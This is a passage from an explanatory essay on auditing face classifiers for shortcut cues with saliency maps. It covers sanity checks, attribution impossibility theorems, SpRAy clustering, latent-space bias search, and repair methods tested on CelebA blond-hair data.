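A heatmap can look sensible even if it has little to do with the network's training. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) therefore proposed replacing the network's trained weights with random ones and making the heatmap again. If the map barely changes, it can't reveal what the network learned.

The paper illustrates this with a linear function, *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Its gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so changing the weights changes the map. For a deep network, the researchers randomised all the weights together, one layer after another, or a single layer while the others stayed the same. A second test compares the original network's heatmaps with those of a network trained on the same images but with shuffled labels.

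According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM were among the methods whose maps did not depend on the model's weights or training data.

Later papers questioned how much the check proves. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods which leave gradients unmodified respond to random weights, but that the outcome depends on how the weights are randomised.

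*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's outcome also depends on the images. The researchers made pictures containing several objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to recognise the shape and another the digit. The heatmaps marked the right object for each network and looked clearly different from those of a random network. Both the input gradient and guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

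The choice of images matters because, when a picture has one prominent object, there is little else for a heatmap to mark, whether or not the network has been trained. CelebA's centred faces may have the same problem. An auditor should therefore repeat the check with the same heatmap method and faces used in the audit. Shuffling the blond labels would be especially useful because it removes any link between hair colour and the label without changing the faces.

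Passing the check is only a minimum requirement. A method that converted the weights into a meaningless pattern would pass, because new weights would give a new pattern. An audit also has to distinguish a trained network that relies on a shortcut from one that doesn't, which is harder than telling a trained network from a random one.

### What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network behaves. This includes inferring whether it uses a misleading feature. The result applies to methods with two properties:

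- Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the photograph and the baseline.
- Linearity means that if one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of their scores.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorems also assume that the auditor knows little about the network except that it belongs to a moderately rich class of models. Neural networks easily form such a class, which contains models that behave very differently but get the same scores.

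A simple example shows how this can happen. Let *h* be the lightness of the hair and *b* the amount of beard, both between 0 and 1. One network ignores beards, and the other does not:

first network: *z* = 2*h*

second network: *z* = 2*h* − 12*b*(1 − *b*)

For a photograph of a blond man with a full beard (*h* = 1, *b* = 1) and a baseline where both values are 0, Integrated Gradients gives the hair a score of 2 in both networks. The beard's score in the second network is the integral of −12(1 − 2α) as α goes from 0 to 1, which is 0, so the two networks get identical scores. But if the man has half a beard, the second network's logit is 2 − 3 = −1, and it no longer classifies him as blond.

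The second network gives logits of 2, −1 and 2 for no beard, half a beard and a full beard, which shows that its output depends on the beard. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of test, in which one defines the exact question and then answers it by running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs. For a face classifier, this means editing the suspected cue in many photographs.

The theorems rule out a general guarantee based on the scores alone, but they don't show that Integrated Gradients fails on every network. For example, it flagged all four shortcut models in Denain and Steinhardt's test. The theorems don't cover Grad-CAM, because its scores need not add up to a difference in output, but this isn't evidence that Grad-CAM is more reliable.

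*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time, where "complete" means that the ranking orders every pair of features. The proof was checked by computer in the proof language Lean.

For the proof, suppose beards and jawlines are equally good signs of gender. One training run may produce a network that relies more on beards, and another may produce an equally good network that relies more on jawlines. A ranking that is faithful to each network must change between them, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of them unless it leaves the two features tied.

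This instability matters more to researchers who want to know what a biased dataset teaches networks in general than to someone auditing a single network, who needs a ranking that is faithful to that network and can accept a different one after retraining. It gives those researchers a good reason to train many networks. However, OSCAR's partial correlations stayed stable over 100 training runs, perhaps because it compares the overall pattern of regions and not the order of two particular features.

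### Finding a cue that nobody suspected

An auditor may see a cue in a heatmap and not recognise it as a problem, as many participants did in the study that asked people to rate dog-breed classifiers. Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, tries to make such cues stand out by grouping similar heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues first shrink the maps, which makes the comparison less sensitive to small shifts. The software then calculates the similarity of each pair of maps *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ, for example as:

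*s*ᵢⱼ = exp(−|*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ|² / 2σ²)

Here σ controls how quickly the similarity falls with distance. The software links each map to its most similar neighbours, then uses the resulting network to give each map a few coordinates, so closely linked maps end up near one another. A person or a clustering program can then look for separate groups. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* adds a score for how clearly the groups in each class separate, so an auditor can begin with the most suspicious classes.

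SpRAy can also use scores from the network's internal layers, where two cues in the same part of the picture may activate different channels, so in principle it could separate hair colour from hair length.

SpRAy did poorly on faces in Delzer and Bender's tests. It failed to recover the gender groups in their blond-hair data and had trouble with the watermark in their smiling data. In one version of the smiling data, only ten unsmiling people had the bold watermark that usually accompanied a smile. SpRAy assigned 30 unsmiling people to this group, but only six of them had the watermark. In another version, it produced no usable groups.

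Even where SpRAy gave usable groups, the researchers had usually drawn them by hand on a plot, knowing which cue they were looking for. They acknowledge that someone without that knowledge might not have obtained the same results. Clear heatmaps didn't always lead to useful groups, and some poor-looking ones did.

Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, search for unknown cues with a network that generates faces. Their method looks for a direction in the generator's latent space that changes the classifier's answer as much as possible. It starts from a random face, moves along the direction in *N* − 1 steps and records the classifier's probability *p* for each image. The method then adjusts the direction to minimise:

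loss = −log [(1/(*N* − 1)) Σ |*p*ᵢ₊₁ − *p*ᵢ|]

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the average change from one to the next is 0.23 and the loss is about 1.5. If they barely change, the loss is very large. The search would otherwise find the target attribute, so a penalty keeps the direction roughly perpendicular to that attribute and to any cues the auditor already knows. A person then looks at the sequence of faces and names what changes.

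Li and Xu applied this search to gender classifiers trained on CelebA and on FFHQ, another set of faces. For the FFHQ classifier, the search found head pose. When they excluded age, eyeglasses, pose and smiling, it found lighting and baldness. Few auditors would have thought of lighting, but some of the changes in probability were small, such as a fall from 1.00 to 0.90.

The numerical results are also weak. Nobody knew the true biases of these classifiers, so Li and Xu estimated which attribute mattered most and compared its direction in latent space with the direction their search found. The cosine of the angle between the two averaged 0.17 on FFHQ and 0.06 on CelebA, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional latent space, the usual size for this kind of generator, have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035, so the search did little better than chance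 on CelebA by this measure.

The study did not include a blond-hair classifier. The search would probably have the same problem there as face editing, because gender and hair colour are hard to change separately.

### Can a repair work when nobody has labelled the cue?

Most repair methods require labels showing which images contain the misleading cue. Delzer and Bender therefore tested several of these methods twice, first with the true labels and then with labels from SpRAy. SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and for neither of the blond-hair datasets. Repairs usually worked less well with these labels than with the true ones.

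Counterfactual knowledge distillation doesn't need such labels. This is the method that edits images until the classifier changes its answer and then adds the false edits to the training data. It gave the highest average accuracy over the four groups in six of the nine datasets and came second in two more. The results for blond hair, with true labels for the methods that need them, were:

| Repair | Average over groups, both classes skewed | Average over groups, one class skewed |
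|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | 76.2% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Training on the worst group | 73.0% | 77.2% |
| P-ClArC | 74.4% | 77.1% |
| RR-ClArC | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 79.1% | 87.2% |

Only the last method made a large difference, but the comparison favoured it. It used a network trained on balanced data to check its edits, while the other methods had only the biased images and their labels. Bender also led the work that introduced this method, so the test is not independent. The researchers repaired only one network per dataset, so the comparison doesn't show how much the results would vary with retraining.

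It was also hard to choose the best version of a repair. The validation set had only two images from each small group, so accuracy in such a group had to be 0%, 50% or 100%. For one of the blond-hair datasets, this led the researchers to apply P-ClArC at the first layer, although the sixth would have worked better on the test images. An auditor with so few images of blond men could easily choose a poor repair, even with a perfect heatmap.

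### Who decides which cue is legitimate?

The repair that worked best relied on a judge that could recognize blond hair. A heatmap doesn't contain that information, so even if it correctly shows that a network uses the eyebrows, it can't show whether the network should use them.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, analyse a similar gap in science. Researchers often train an accurate model, explain it and then treat the explanation as a discovery about the world. Oh and Jin argue that this reasoning combines two separate checks. Reliability means that the model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness means that the explanation matches the model. Neither check tests whether the model reaches its answers by the process that produces the real outcomes.

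A model can predict perfectly from a correlation, so better models and better explanations don't close this gap. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis, but support for it must come from elsewhere, such as established theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself.

In one of Delzer and Bender's medical datasets, the task is to decide from microscope images whether an ovarian follicle, the structure that contains an egg cell, has started to grow. The proper criterion is the number of cell layers around the egg. Size is misleading but usually gives the right answer, because 83% of the follicles that had not started to grow were small and 80% of the growing ones were large. A heatmap that marked the whole follicle would be consistent with either criterion. Even if a test identified size as the cue, we would need knowledge of biology to recognize that it was the wrong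 one.

The gap is narrower for CelebA because people define the task. Whoever commissions a blond-hair classifier can decide that beards and hair length don't count. But some cases remain unclear, such as Zhang and colleagues' example of rosy cheeks as evidence of lipstick, since the two are only indirectly related. They also discuss neckties and moustaches, which describe different parts of a person but are both related to being male. Their method lets users decide which relations are acceptable and leave out the doubtful ones, so two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same network.

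Eyebrow colour is a similar cue for blond hair. It is reasonable evidence if "blond" means a person's natural colour, but misleading if the label describes the hair in the photograph, which may be dyed. Photographs of people whose hair and eyebrows differ in colour would show how often the cue fails, but the auditor would still have to decide which meaning of "blond" to use when labelling them.
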